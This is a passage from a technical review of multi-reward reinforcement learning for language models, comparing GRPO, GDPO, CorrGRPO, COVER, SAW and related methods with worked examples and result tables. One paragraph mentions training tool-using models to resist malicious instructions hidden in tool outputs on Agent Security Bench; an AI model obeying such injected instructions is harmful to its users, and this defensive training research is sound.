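GDPO still ranks the rollouts within a group by a weighted sum of rewards. The effective weight on each reward is the designer's weight divided by that reward's standard deviation in the group, so it changes from prompt to prompt. Liu and colleagues count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO can produce more, and the gap grows with the number of rollouts or rewards. A higher count is weak evidence of a better signal, because adding random noise to the rewards would also raise it.

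### Rare successes count for more

The dependence on rarity can work against the designer. *TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason in fewer tokens, considers a yes-or-no reward that $k$ of $G$ rollouts earn. It gives the standard deviation as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, dividing by $G$ instead of $G-1$. This is smallest when successes or failures are rare, so GRPO with a single reward, which divides by the standard deviation, already gives those rare outcomes large advantages.

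Suppose one rollout in a group of eight passes a format check and four others give the correct answer. When the two rewards are normalised separately, the rollout that passes the format check gets an advantage of 2.47 for format, and each correct rollout gets 0.94 for correctness. The table gives the combined advantages without GDPO's batch step, which would multiply every value in the GDPO column by the same number.

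| Rollouts | Correct | Right format | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | +0.72 | +0.58 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.72 | +1.54 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.21 | −1.29 |

GDPO rewards a wrong answer in the right format more than twice as strongly as a correct answer in the wrong format. A designer could prevent this by giving format a weight below 0.66, but that threshold depends on how many rollouts pass each check. If four rollouts pass each check, any weight below 1 is enough.

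*TRiMS* addresses a related problem in training with a single reward. Cutting off long responses left few successes in each group, and the resulting large advantages made training unstable. *TRiMS* therefore still subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Doing the same for each reward in GDPO would keep rewards with larger scales from dominating, without making a success worth more just because it was rare in its group. However, hard prompts with few correct answers would count for less, as they would if the division were removed altogether.

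### Experiments on tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, using 4,000 examples and four rollouts per prompt. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table gives results averaged over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
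|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures at both sizes, though its lead on format was only 0.6 points for the larger model. The experiment doesn't show that collapse caused the difference, because the correctness reward had a range six times as wide as the format reward and could easily dominate a plain sum. GDPO puts the two on the same scale, and GRPO might have gained as much from scaling down the correctness reward.

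Differences in reward scale may also explain the 0% for format when advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. With four rollouts, a lone success can be 4.5 points above the mean on correctness but only 0.75 on format. Without the division, the small differences in groups that vary only in format are not scaled up, so those groups have little effect on the update. Removing the division does reduce collapse, since totals of 0 and 1 then give ±0.5 while totals of 0 and 2 give ±1. The test is poor evidence against removing it when rewards have similar ranges.

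The mathematics experiment described earlier, which rewarded correctness and brevity, also covered two smaller models. Their accuracy was:

| Test set | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: before | GRPO | GDPO | Qwen3-4B: before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 84.3% | 83.6% | 86.2% | 94.6% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| AIME | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| AMC | 62.0% | 64.5% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 84.3% |
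| Minerva | 38.4% | 43.5% | 44.0% | 50.7% | 52.4% | 51.9% |
| Olympiad | 44.1% | 44.3% | 46.6% | 65.7% | 66.8% | 67.5% |

Liu and colleagues say that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO. Across three models and five test sets, GDPO was more accurate in ten of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. The largest gap, 6.3 points on AIME, amounts to about two problems. Each figure averages 16 answers per problem, which reduces noise in testing but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. When the 1.5B model was trained with GRPO, its correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while with GDPO it kept rising.

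The length results are more consistent. GDPO left fewer responses over the limit in all 15 comparisons, probably in part because it emphasises rare outcomes. When only one of 16 responses is too long, GDPO gives it −3.75 on the length reward. Under GRPO, the same violation contributes only about −1.6 if eight of the 16 are correct and length is unrelated to correctness. The same emphasis gave the format check too much weight, but here it enforces a limit that the designer wanted.

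Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model on 24,000 programming problems. With rewards for passing tests and for brevity, which counted only if the program passed every test, GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more of the tests than GRPO on four test sets. When they added a reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed almost the same share of tests, but GDPO had fewer errors and fewer overlong responses on all four sets. On Codeforces problems, 13.6% of its responses were too long, compared with 16.9% for GRPO.

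### Correlated rewards

Adding rewards first also makes the size of an update depend on whether the rewards rise and fall together. For two rewards with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, GRPO divides by

$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

If both rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the divisor is 0.97 when $\rho$ is 0.9, 0.71 when it is 0, and 0.22 when it is −0.9. A rollout whose total is 0.1 above average then gets an advantage of 0.10, 0.14 or 0.45. The same difference in total reward therefore produces a larger advantage when the objectives compete.

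Normalising rewards after adding them can amplify noise. Suppose two correct answers are hard to read and two wrong ones are easy. Correctness scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a learned readability scorer gives 0.11, 0.09, 1.10 and 1.10. The totals are 1.11, 1.09, 1.10 and 1.10. GRPO gives the two correct answers advantages of +1.22 and −1.22, although they differ only by 0.02 on an imprecise scorer. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, identify this amplification as one reason to prefer GDPO. In this example, GDPO's sums for the same two answers are only about +0.02 and −0.02, because it divides each reward by that reward's own spread, which is large.

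Hu and colleagues focus on the way correlation and scale mix in GRPO's divisor. In their example with three rewards, the first two are almost perfectly correlated, but the third varies so widely that it alone makes up 91% of the variance of the total. Their method, CorrGRPO, keeps the sum of the rewards and replaces the divisor with one that uses only correlations:

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_k (r_{k,i}-\bar r_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_l \rho_{kl}}}$$

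Here $\bar r_k$ is the group's mean for reward $k$, and $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$. The divisor grows as these correlations increase.

Hu and colleagues show that CorrGRPO's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by one positive number per group. This changes the weight of each prompt but leaves the collapse within a group, because two rollouts with the same total still get the same advantage. CorrGRPO also does not reliably protect against noise. In the readability example, the two correct answers still get +0.71 and −0.71, because strongly negative correlations shrink its divisor too.

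It nevertheless did well in their experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on 2,641 programming problems with seven rewards, including valid syntax, passing every test and speed. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four test sets.

| Model | Before | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
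| 3B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

On the 228 test problems from the same source as the training data, the 7B model solved 55 with CorrGRPO, 37 with GDPO and 36 with GRPO. Hu and colleagues also trained models to use tools while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the tools' output, a task in which usefulness and security can conflict. On Agent Security Bench, a 7B model scored 31.4% on a combined measure of usefulness and security with GRPO and 47.9% with CorrGRPO. The gain was much smaller for an 8B model, which scored 57.4% with GRPO and 58.6% with CorrGRPO.

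If a method that does not change GRPO's ranking within each group can beat GDPO, collapse may matter less than how strongly different prompts affect the update. Smaller updates could also be part of the explanation. The seven coding rewards can total at most 1.5, so the standard deviation of the total is seldom much above 0.75. CorrGRPO's divisor is at least 2.6 if all seven vary and none are negatively correlated, which makes its advantages less than about a third the size of GRPO's. The models' outputs also stayed more varied for longer in several settings, as one would expect from smaller updates. A GRPO run with a lower learning rate would help separate these explanations.

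Neither method stops overlapping rewards from counting several times. A program that passes its tests must also have valid syntax, compile and run, so one success can earn four rewards. Hu and colleagues mention RDPO, a method Bai and colleagues proposed in 2026, which targets this overlap by transforming the rewards to remove their correlations before adding them.

### Comparisons by other researchers

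The coding results also include a test of GDPO by researchers who did not design it. GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at 7B. However, Hu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and the comparison depends on where they applied the weights. Their recipe gives passing every test a weight of 0.60 and correct format a weight of 0.05. GDPO's first step cancels any weight already included in a reward, so format counted as much as passing the tests unless they applied the weights after that step.

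Other groups report clearer gains. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with one reward for answer clustering and format and another for the model's certainty in its own response, changing only how advantages were computed. With separate standardisation, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reached 73.0% and held up through training, whereas with the summed reward it peaked early and gradually declined. The paper attributes this to scale, because the reward with the higher variance dominates a plain sum, whatever weights the designer intended.

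Chen and colleagues found that GDPO raised average accuracy by 2% over GRPO when they trained models to answer questions about images. Ye and colleagues also report better results than with GRPO for image captions, but the main gains they report, such as 13.6 points on a test of caption accuracy and completeness, are for the full method over an untrained baseline and include the effect of new rewards.

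## Why does one objective get worse while the total score rises?

Normalising each reward separately stops one from dominating the others just because its scale is larger, but a policy can still raise the total by giving up one objective for another. Lu and Jiang trained a small model to summarise news articles with three equally weighted rewards: one for covering the content of a reference summary, one for adding nothing that the reference lacks, and one for brevity. The summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. The score for adding nothing extra rose from 0.155 to 0.794, while coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Lu and Jiang call it cross-objective interference when training on a combined score improves some objectives while another declines.

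### The covariance law

The covariance of two rewards is positive if responses that score above average on one tend to score above average on the other, and negative if those responses tend to score below average on the other. Lu and Jiang prove that, for a small enough step, the sign of the covariance between an objective and the combined score determines whether the objective rises or falls.

Their proof considers an idealised update. It raises the expected combined score $s$ as far as it can, less a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. The solution multiplies the probability of each response $y$ by $e^{\eta s(y)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1+\eta s$, so

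$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\approx p(y)\big[1+\eta\,(s(y)-\mathbb{E}[s])\big]$$

Each response gains or loses probability in proportion to its distance from the average score. Multiplying these changes by the reward $r_m$ and adding them up gives the change in that objective's average:

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r_m]\approx\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)$$

With many prompts, the covariance is the average of the values within each prompt. If $s$ is a weighted sum with weights $w_j$, it splits into parts:

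$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)=\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j)$$

One part is the covariance of $r_m$ with itself, or its variance, which can't be negative. So each reward pushes its own objective up, while the other rewards can push it up or down.

Suppose a policy gives four responses equally often, with accuracy 1, 1, 0 and 0 and brevity 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. Accuracy has a variance of 0.25, brevity has a variance of 0.17, and their covariance is −0.20. If brevity has weight $w$ and accuracy has weight $1-w$, accuracy changes in proportion to $0.25(1-w)-0.20w$, so it falls once $w$ passes 0.25/0.45, or about 56%. The table gives the changes for a step size of 1.

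| Weight on brevity | Accuracy | Brevity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.0250 | −0.0150 | +0.0050 |
| 55% | +0.0025 | +0.0035 | +0.0031 |
| 70% | −0.0650 | +0.0590 | +0.0218 |

The combined score rises in every row because its covariance with itself is its variance, which is positive. A rising total is therefore not evidence that every objective is improving. Both objectives improve only if brevity has between 54% and 56% of the weight, which rules out equal weights.

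The range of weights that improves both objectives depends on which responses the policy already gives. Suppose it also gives a fifth response, as often as each of the other four, that is both correct and as brief as possible. Both objectives then improve for any weight on brevity between 41% and 67%. The covariances also change as the policy changes during training, so weights that suit the first hundred updates may not suit the next hundred.

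Many small updates can add up to a large loss of accuracy. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses, and the less accurate one has a combined score 0.1 higher. With a step size of 1, each update adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the less accurate response, so its share of outputs rises from 10% to 90% in 44 updates.

When GDPO normalises two rewards separately and weights them equally, the covariance of the first with the advantage is $\sigma_1(1+\rho)$, where $\sigma_1$ is the first reward's standard deviation and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. This is never negative, so to first order neither objective should fall. In the four-response example, $\rho$ is −0.97, so both would rise, but slowly. This guarantee does not hold with three rewards, because two of them can both be negatively correlated with the third.

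### Nine algorithms, six datasets

Lu and Jiang tried nine scalarisation methods, of which five work on the rewards and four combine the gradients of the separate objectives. The six datasets cover mathematics, coding, instruction following, safety and summarisation, and the nine models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Simple rules compute almost all the rewards. Most runs used REINFORCE, a related algorithm that is older than GRPO, without clipping.

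The most detailed results are for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. The clarity reward checks for a marked final answer and signs of step-by-step structure, such as numbered items. Lu and Jiang counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range, while another improved afterwards. Of 30 runs on three small models, 19 showed interference, and accuracy fell each time. Eighteen of the 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models. With GRPO, 21 of 30 runs showed interference, again all but one on Qwen2.5.

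Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each objective alone. The results are averages over three runs at the end of training.

| Rewards used | Accuracy | Clarity | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

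When accuracy was the only reward, the model's accuracy fell 0.059 from its peak, compared with 0.141 with all three rewards, so instability explains less than half of the fall. The accuracy-only model also reached a clarity of 0.893 without any reward for clarity, which suggests that the pressure to be brief caused most of the fall. The model's accuracy was only 0.020 before training, so even training with all three rewards raised it substantially overall. The instruction-tuned version began at 0.48 and ended between 0.38 and 0.46, depending on the algorithm, so training lowered its accuracy overall.

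Accuracy on mathematics problems also fell in two larger models, from a peak of 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from a starting value of 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B. Qwen3-8B-Base instead improved from 0.31 to 0.80 on MATH-500. Its responses also shortened, but only to about 650 tokens, while the other models' responses ended at around 100. In coding, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19.

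The conciseness reward probably made these results worse than a fixed limit would have. A response receives the reward if it is shorter than the average of all training responses so far, so the threshold falls as the policy's responses get shorter. Under the 4,000-token limit that Liu and colleagues used in their GDPO experiments, a response that already meets the limit gets no extra reward for being shorter.

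### Falls that the law does not predict

The size of an objective's covariance with the combined score follows its speed of improvement fairly well. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 in the first 35 updates and then levelled off. The covariance averaged 0.057 during the rise and 0.009 afterwards.

The sign of the covariance is a poorer guide to which objectives decline. Its clearest success is on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where "helpfulness" is a word count capped at 150. Helpfulness had negative covariance on 42% of training prompts and fell by 0.04. But its average covariance was slightly positive, and the fall was barely larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 0.50 to 0.36, and the coding pass rate also fell, although both had negative covariance on almost no prompts. Summary coverage collapsed with negative covariance on only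 1.9% of prompts.

Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to the law describing only one update. That can't be the whole explanation, because a series of small enough updates should add up to a rise if the covariance stays positive. Two other differences between the law and the experiments probably matter. The idealised update adjusts the probability of each response independently, while a real update changes parameters that all prompts share. The covariances also come from training prompts, while accuracy is measured on test prompts. Lu and Jiang used 60% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing, which for MATH-500 means 300 training problems and 100 test problems. The GDPO run in which Qwen3-4B lost accuracy on AIME is similarly hard to explain, since its two rewards were weighted equally.

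To explain why some models suffer and others do not, Lu and Jiang propose a second mechanism. It rests on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla V\|^2\ge\mu\,(V^*-V)$$

where $V$ is the expected combined score, $V^*$ is its best possible value and $\mu$ is a positive constant. When the condition holds, the gradient cannot vanish while the policy is still far from the best score. When it fails, training can stall at a policy that does well only on the easy objectives. They derive

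$$\mu=\frac{1}{2B}\left(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\,s^*\gamma-2B\,\sigma_{\max}\right)$$

Here $p^*$ is the probability that the policy already assigns to the best response, $s^*$ is that response's combined score and $B$ is a bound on the scores. The constant $\gamma$ is larger when the gradients from different tokens reinforce one another, and $\sigma_{\max}$ measures how strongly a change in parameters can affect the model's predictions. On this account, a model that already gives good responses fairly often can more easily improve every objective.

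That is plausible for Qwen3, but Lu and Jiang did not measure $\mu$, because calculating the quantities in it takes too much compute for current language models. $\mu$ may also rarely be positive for long answers, even on models that train well. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003, which makes the first term tiny. Even a positive $\mu$ would guarantee progress only on the total score, which can rise while one objective gets worse.

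### COVER: raising the weight of an objective that stops gaining

The covariance law suggests monitoring each objective's covariance during training and intervening when it gets too low. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER (COVariance-floor Enforced Reweighting), does this after each batch. It computes the covariance $c_m$ between reward $m$ and the clipped advantage, keeps a moving average $\bar c_m$ to reduce noise, and raises the weight if that average is below a target $c_m^*$:

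$$w_m\leftarrow w_m\exp\big(\alpha\max(0,\;c_m^*-\bar c_m)\big)$$

The rate $\alpha$ sets how fast weights grow. COVER never lowers a weight directly, although an objective's share of the total falls when another weight rises. If every objective meets its target, training continues with an ordinary weighted sum. COVER adds negligible computation.

The table gives the effect of different accuracy targets on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. A target of zero is the plain weighted sum.

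| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 189 |

The measured covariance was usually between 0.05 and 0.16. Setting a target in that range made no difference. Targets of 0.20 or more were never reached, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every update. The useful settings therefore amount to a schedule that keeps shifting weight to accuracy, and a designer might get the same benefit from a preset schedule without measuring any covariances.

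COVER looks better in single training runs than in repeated ones. With one run per method on this model, COVER fell 0.04 from its peak and the weighted sum fell 0.14. In a shorter comparison with three runs each, COVER fell 0.157 and the weighted sum 0.141. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but the weighted sum's result varied widely between runs. Higher targets did not reliably prevent a collapse.

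COVER works best when an objective declines slowly. On the coding problems, it reduced the drop in pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, though the responses were somewhat less concise. In summarisation, coverage lost nearly half its value within ten updates. By then COVER had raised coverage's share of the weight only from 33% to 35%, and coverage ended no higher than with fixed weights.

A low covariance can also mean that an objective has no room left to improve. In the safety experiment, a toxicity classifier rated responses 0.999 for harmlessness before training began. COVER still raised the weight on harmlessness at every update, until it reached about 71% of the total weight. This did no visible harm, but it shows that covariance alone isn't enough to distinguish a stuck objective from one that is already satisfied.

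### Weights that follow learning progress

Other methods try to put effort where there is most left to learn. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, proposed two versions. The first tracks the hypervolume, which is the volume of the region that the checkpoints so far dominate. If one checkpoint scores 0.8 on accuracy and 0.5 on brevity, it covers an area of 0.40, and a later one at 0.6 and 0.7 adds 0.12. The method multiplies every reward in the next batch by

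$$0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta\mathrm{HV})$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$ is the added volume. The factor is 0.5 after a checkpoint that adds nothing and 0.68 after one that adds 0.12. Because it applies to all the rewards equally, it changes the size of the update and leaves the balance between objectives alone. GRPO's division by the standard deviation should cancel even that, so the mixed results under GRPO may be little more than noise.

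The second version does change the balance. It computes the gradient $g_i$ of each objective and updates the weights by

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\exp\Big(\tfrac{\eta}{\mu}\,g_i\cdot\sum_k g_k\Big)$$

followed by rescaling so that they add up to 1. In this formula, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ limits how fast the weights move. An objective gains weight if its own gradient is large or points the same way as the others. On Qwen3-8B, the weight on conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2, most of it going to accuracy. Under GRPO, the method reached an average accuracy of 0.836 with 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.980. Equal fixed weights gave 0.830, 861 tokens and 0.960.

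Qwen3 is the model family that mostly avoids interference. Lu and colleagues acknowledge limited gains on Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, where shorter responses always came with lower accuracy. When Lu and Jiang later ran the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, its final accuracy was 0.361, compared with 0.359 for equal weights.

Computing a gradient for every objective is also slow. SAW, or Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, needs only the average and the standard deviation of each reward over the batch. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, set each weight in proportion to the coefficient of variation:

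$$w_k=\frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l/\mu_l}$$

where $\mu_k$ now stands for the average of reward $k$. A yes-or-no reward that 95% of responses earn has a coefficient of 0.23, and one that half of them earn has a coefficient of 1, so their weights are 19% and 81%. The formula needs positive averages, so rewards that can be negative have to be shifted first, which changes their coefficients.

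SAW added less than 3% to training time in tests by He and colleagues, while gradient-based weighting added between 159% and 189%. The improvements were small. On the Berkeley tool-use test, SAW raised the accuracy of a 1.5B model from 32.6% to 33.5% under GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% under GDPO. For a 3B model, the gains were 0.1 and 1.0 points. Each figure averages four evaluations, not four training runs. The tests covered only two rewards at a time. In the tool-use runs, correctness levelled off within about 30 updates and format took longer, so it is risky to assume in advance which objective is easier.

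In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) adjust each reward's weight according to its average. Their method, SA-MRPO, standardises each reward as GDPO does and multiplies its weight by $(1-s_k)^\gamma$, where $s_k$ is the batch average as a fraction of the possible range and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment. They also made the broadest comparison of these methods by a team other than their inventors. They trained a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 for correctness and short responses, and measured accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

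| Method | AIME accuracy | Average accuracy | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 8.3% | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 22.2% | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 25.6% | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 28.3% | 49.9% | 856 |

Two other adaptive methods, DVAO and GD²PO, averaged 40.0% and 39.5%, below plain GDPO. SAW did well for a baseline in a competing method's paper. It trailed SA-MRPO by 2.5 points, which is close to the variation between training runs, and Wang and colleagues chose $\gamma$ for this setting. Every method, including SA-MRPO, scored more than 20 points below the untrained model on AIME, the hardest set. SA-MRPO beat the untrained model on average only because its gains on easier problems outweighed that loss.

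Methods that shift weight away from satisfied objectives are risky for safety. If 99.9% of responses pass a safety check, the safety score's coefficient of variation is about 0.03, and SAW gives it almost no weight until failures become more common. Wang and colleagues note that their method does not guarantee that a satisfied objective stays satisfied. Designers can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but a constraint with a set limit addresses the problem more directly. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which trains a model to suggest image edits, keeps three of its five weights fixed and adjusts the other two, for length and diversity, based on the gap between current performance and a stated target.

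Changing an objective's weight doesn't help if all the responses score the same on that objective, because its covariance with everything is then zero. *Studying the Korean Word-Chain Game with RLVR* (Rho, 2025) gives a simple example. Each word in the game must start with the previous word's last syllable, but Korean sound rules let players alter certain syllables. A 7B model learned to copy the syllable and never tried the altered form, even where copying produced a non-word. All its attempts then earned the same reward, and changing the scale of the rewards made no difference. The model learned the rule quickly once Rho rewarded the altered form specifically and began training with only the words that allow it.

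### Methods that combine gradients

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, faced a similar problem well before language models. They usually attribute it to gradient conflict, which occurs when the gradients of two objectives have a negative inner product, so that a step along one gradient makes the other objective worse.

MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, updates the model using the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. Unless that average is zero, the update improves every objective to first order. This can favour an objective that needs little improvement. If two gradients are at right angles and one is three times as long as the other, MGDA gives 90% of the weight to the shorter one. GradNorm adjusts the weights to keep gradient sizes balanced. Nash-MTL treats the update as a bargaining problem between the tasks,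 and FAMO aims for similar rates of progress on all of them. PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with another.

Lu and Jiang adapted the first four of these methods to language models, with poor results. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, MGDA's accuracy fell 0.42 from its peak, the largest drop of any method. On IFEval, MGDA and FAMO raised the word-count reward to its maximum but satisfied only 54% and 49% of the instructions, compared with 69% for a plain weighted sum. Nash-MTL's word-count score varied so much between runs that its average of 0.63 is not a reliable measure.

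These methods may have had little conflict to remove. Lu and Jiang measured the angles between the objectives' gradients and found that the inner products were mostly positive or close to zero throughout training. Negative covariances were also rare on MATH-500, so neither first-order measure explains the accuracy lost there.

### Whether fixed weights do as well

Even in ordinary multi-task learning, the case for specialised methods is weaker than it once looked. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared them with simply adding the tasks' losses and using standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques. The plain sum matched or beat the specialised methods on popular supervised and reinforcement learning problems. Kurin and colleagues suggest that many of those methods work partly as regularisation, which a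 developer can get by simpler means.

Some of the evidence for dynamic weights in language models has the same weakness. Lu and colleagues compared their gradient-based method with fixed weights under a decaying learning rate. In their other experiment, they kept the learning rate constant, and fixed weights of 0.25 on accuracy and 0.375 on each of the other two objectives gave almost the same results as the dynamic method, with an accuracy of 0.837, 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970. The training settings differed in other ways too, but a better-tuned baseline could have removed most of the reported advantage.

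Lu and Jiang tested this on IFEval by fixing the weights at COVER's averages over training. COVER satisfied 71% of the instructions and the fixed weights 68%, so the timing of the changes may matter a little, though the fixed weights scored slightly higher on word count. Moving more than half of the weight to word count gave 0.993 on that objective, 0.612 on instructions and 0.957 on conciseness, for a total of 2.56. Training with equal weights is meant to maximise this total but reached only 2.31. Conciseness is measured relative to each run's own history, so the totals are not strictly comparable. Still, training with equal weights evidently stopped well short of the best equally weighted score, since a search over fixed weights found a higher one.

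Wang and colleagues did not include a lower fixed weight on length in their main comparison. At the average rewards they report for SA-MRPO, about 0.53 for correctness and 0.92 for length, their formula gives length roughly a quarter of the weight of correctness. A fixed weight of 0.25 on length would therefore be an obvious baseline. It is also the setting at which Liu and colleagues first saw a clear effect from reducing the weight on length.

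Searching for good fixed weights is easy at the scale of these experiments, which use models of at most 8 billion parameters and often only a few hundred updates. Trying four settings takes four training runs, which is manageable for a 1.5B model but requires a great deal of compute for a very large one. A method like SAW, which adds less than 3% to a single run, could be worth using for very large models even if it only matched the best fixed weights. No one has yet tested whether it would match them over a long run with more than two rewards.

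## Which part of a response should each reward act on?

Changing an objective's weight changes how much it counts, but GRPO still gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose the parent now asks for the most medicine the child may have in 24 hours. The chart allows four doses of 7.5 ml, so the answer is 30 ml. The policy has to describe the chart, do the sum and state its confidence. Two of its responses are:

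- "The chart lists 7.5 ml, up to four times a day. That makes 28 ml. Confidence: 20%."
- "The chart lists 10 ml, up to three times a day. That makes 30 ml. Confidence: 90%."

A verifier that checks only the total fails the first response and passes the second. Training then makes the first response's accurate reading and sensible doubt less likely, along with its bad arithmetic, and the second response's misreading more likely. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a response caused its score.

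Much of the misplaced credit averages out over enough rollouts. Accurate readings of the picture lead to right answers more often than misreadings do, so on balance training reinforces them, and giving each part its own credit mainly reduces noise. Averaging doesn't help when guessing works about as well as looking at the picture, or when one part of a response can raise another part's reward in a way the designer did not intend.

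### One advantage per block

*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) divides a response into consecutive blocks. Each block $k$ has its own reward $r_k$, and the advantage computed from that reward applies only to the tokens in that block. The training objective averages over the tokens in each block before adding the blocks together, so a one-line confidence statement counts as much as a page of working.

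Their main experiment uses two blocks, a solution to a mathematics problem and a statement of confidence. The solution earns $c=1$ if it is right and $c=0$ if it is wrong. A stated confidence $q$ earns $-(q-c)^2$, which is highest on average when $q$ equals the true probability that the solution is right.

Every solution in a group starts from the same prompt, so the group's mean reward is a fair baseline for the first block. But each confidence statement follows a different solution. Its ideal baseline is the reward to expect given the prompt $x$ and everything written so far:

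$$b_k=\mathbb{E}\left[r_k\mid x,\,X_{<k}\right]$$

Estimating this directly would require sampling many confidence statements after every solution, which takes too much compute for long responses. The outcome-conditioned baseline uses only the rollouts already in the group. It splits them into subgroups by the outcome of the earlier blocks, here whether the solution is right, and takes the mean reward within each subgroup.

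Suppose two of four solutions are right. The last three columns show the advantage the confidence statement would get from one summed reward, its own reward with the group mean as baseline, and its own reward with the outcome-conditioned baseline. As in the experiments, advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.

| Solution | Confidence | Confidence reward | Summed reward | Group mean | Outcome-conditioned |
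|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | −0.01 | +0.645 | +0.145 | +0.040 |
| Right | 70% | −0.09 | +0.565 | +0.065 | −0.040 |
| Wrong | 40% | −0.16 | −0.505 | −0.005 | +0.100 |
| Wrong | 60% | −0.36 | −0.705 | −0.205 | −0.100 |

After a wrong solution, stating 40% confidence is better than stating 60%, but only the outcome-conditioned baseline gives the 40% statement a clearly positive advantage. Using the group mean as the baseline would produce nearly the same average update over many samples, because the group mean barely depends on any one statement, but the individual updates would be noisier.

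Apart from sampling noise, the outcome-conditioned baseline is exact if the solution affects the confidence reward only through being right or wrong. The baseline also needs several right and several wrong solutions. If only one of 32 solutions is right, that rollout's reward is its own baseline, so its confidence statement gets an advantage of zero. Training on the statements after the 31 wrong solutions still lowers confidence. Pavlenko and colleagues suggest using larger groups or blending the subgroup's mean reward with the whole group's.

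### Results with stated confidence

Pavlenko and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on 25,000 mathematics problems. They compared their method with RLCR, an earlier method that applies a single reward, $c-(q-c)^2$, to the whole response. Each cell below gives accuracy and then calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Model and test | RLCR | Blocks, group mean | Blocks, outcome-conditioned |
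|---|---|---|---|
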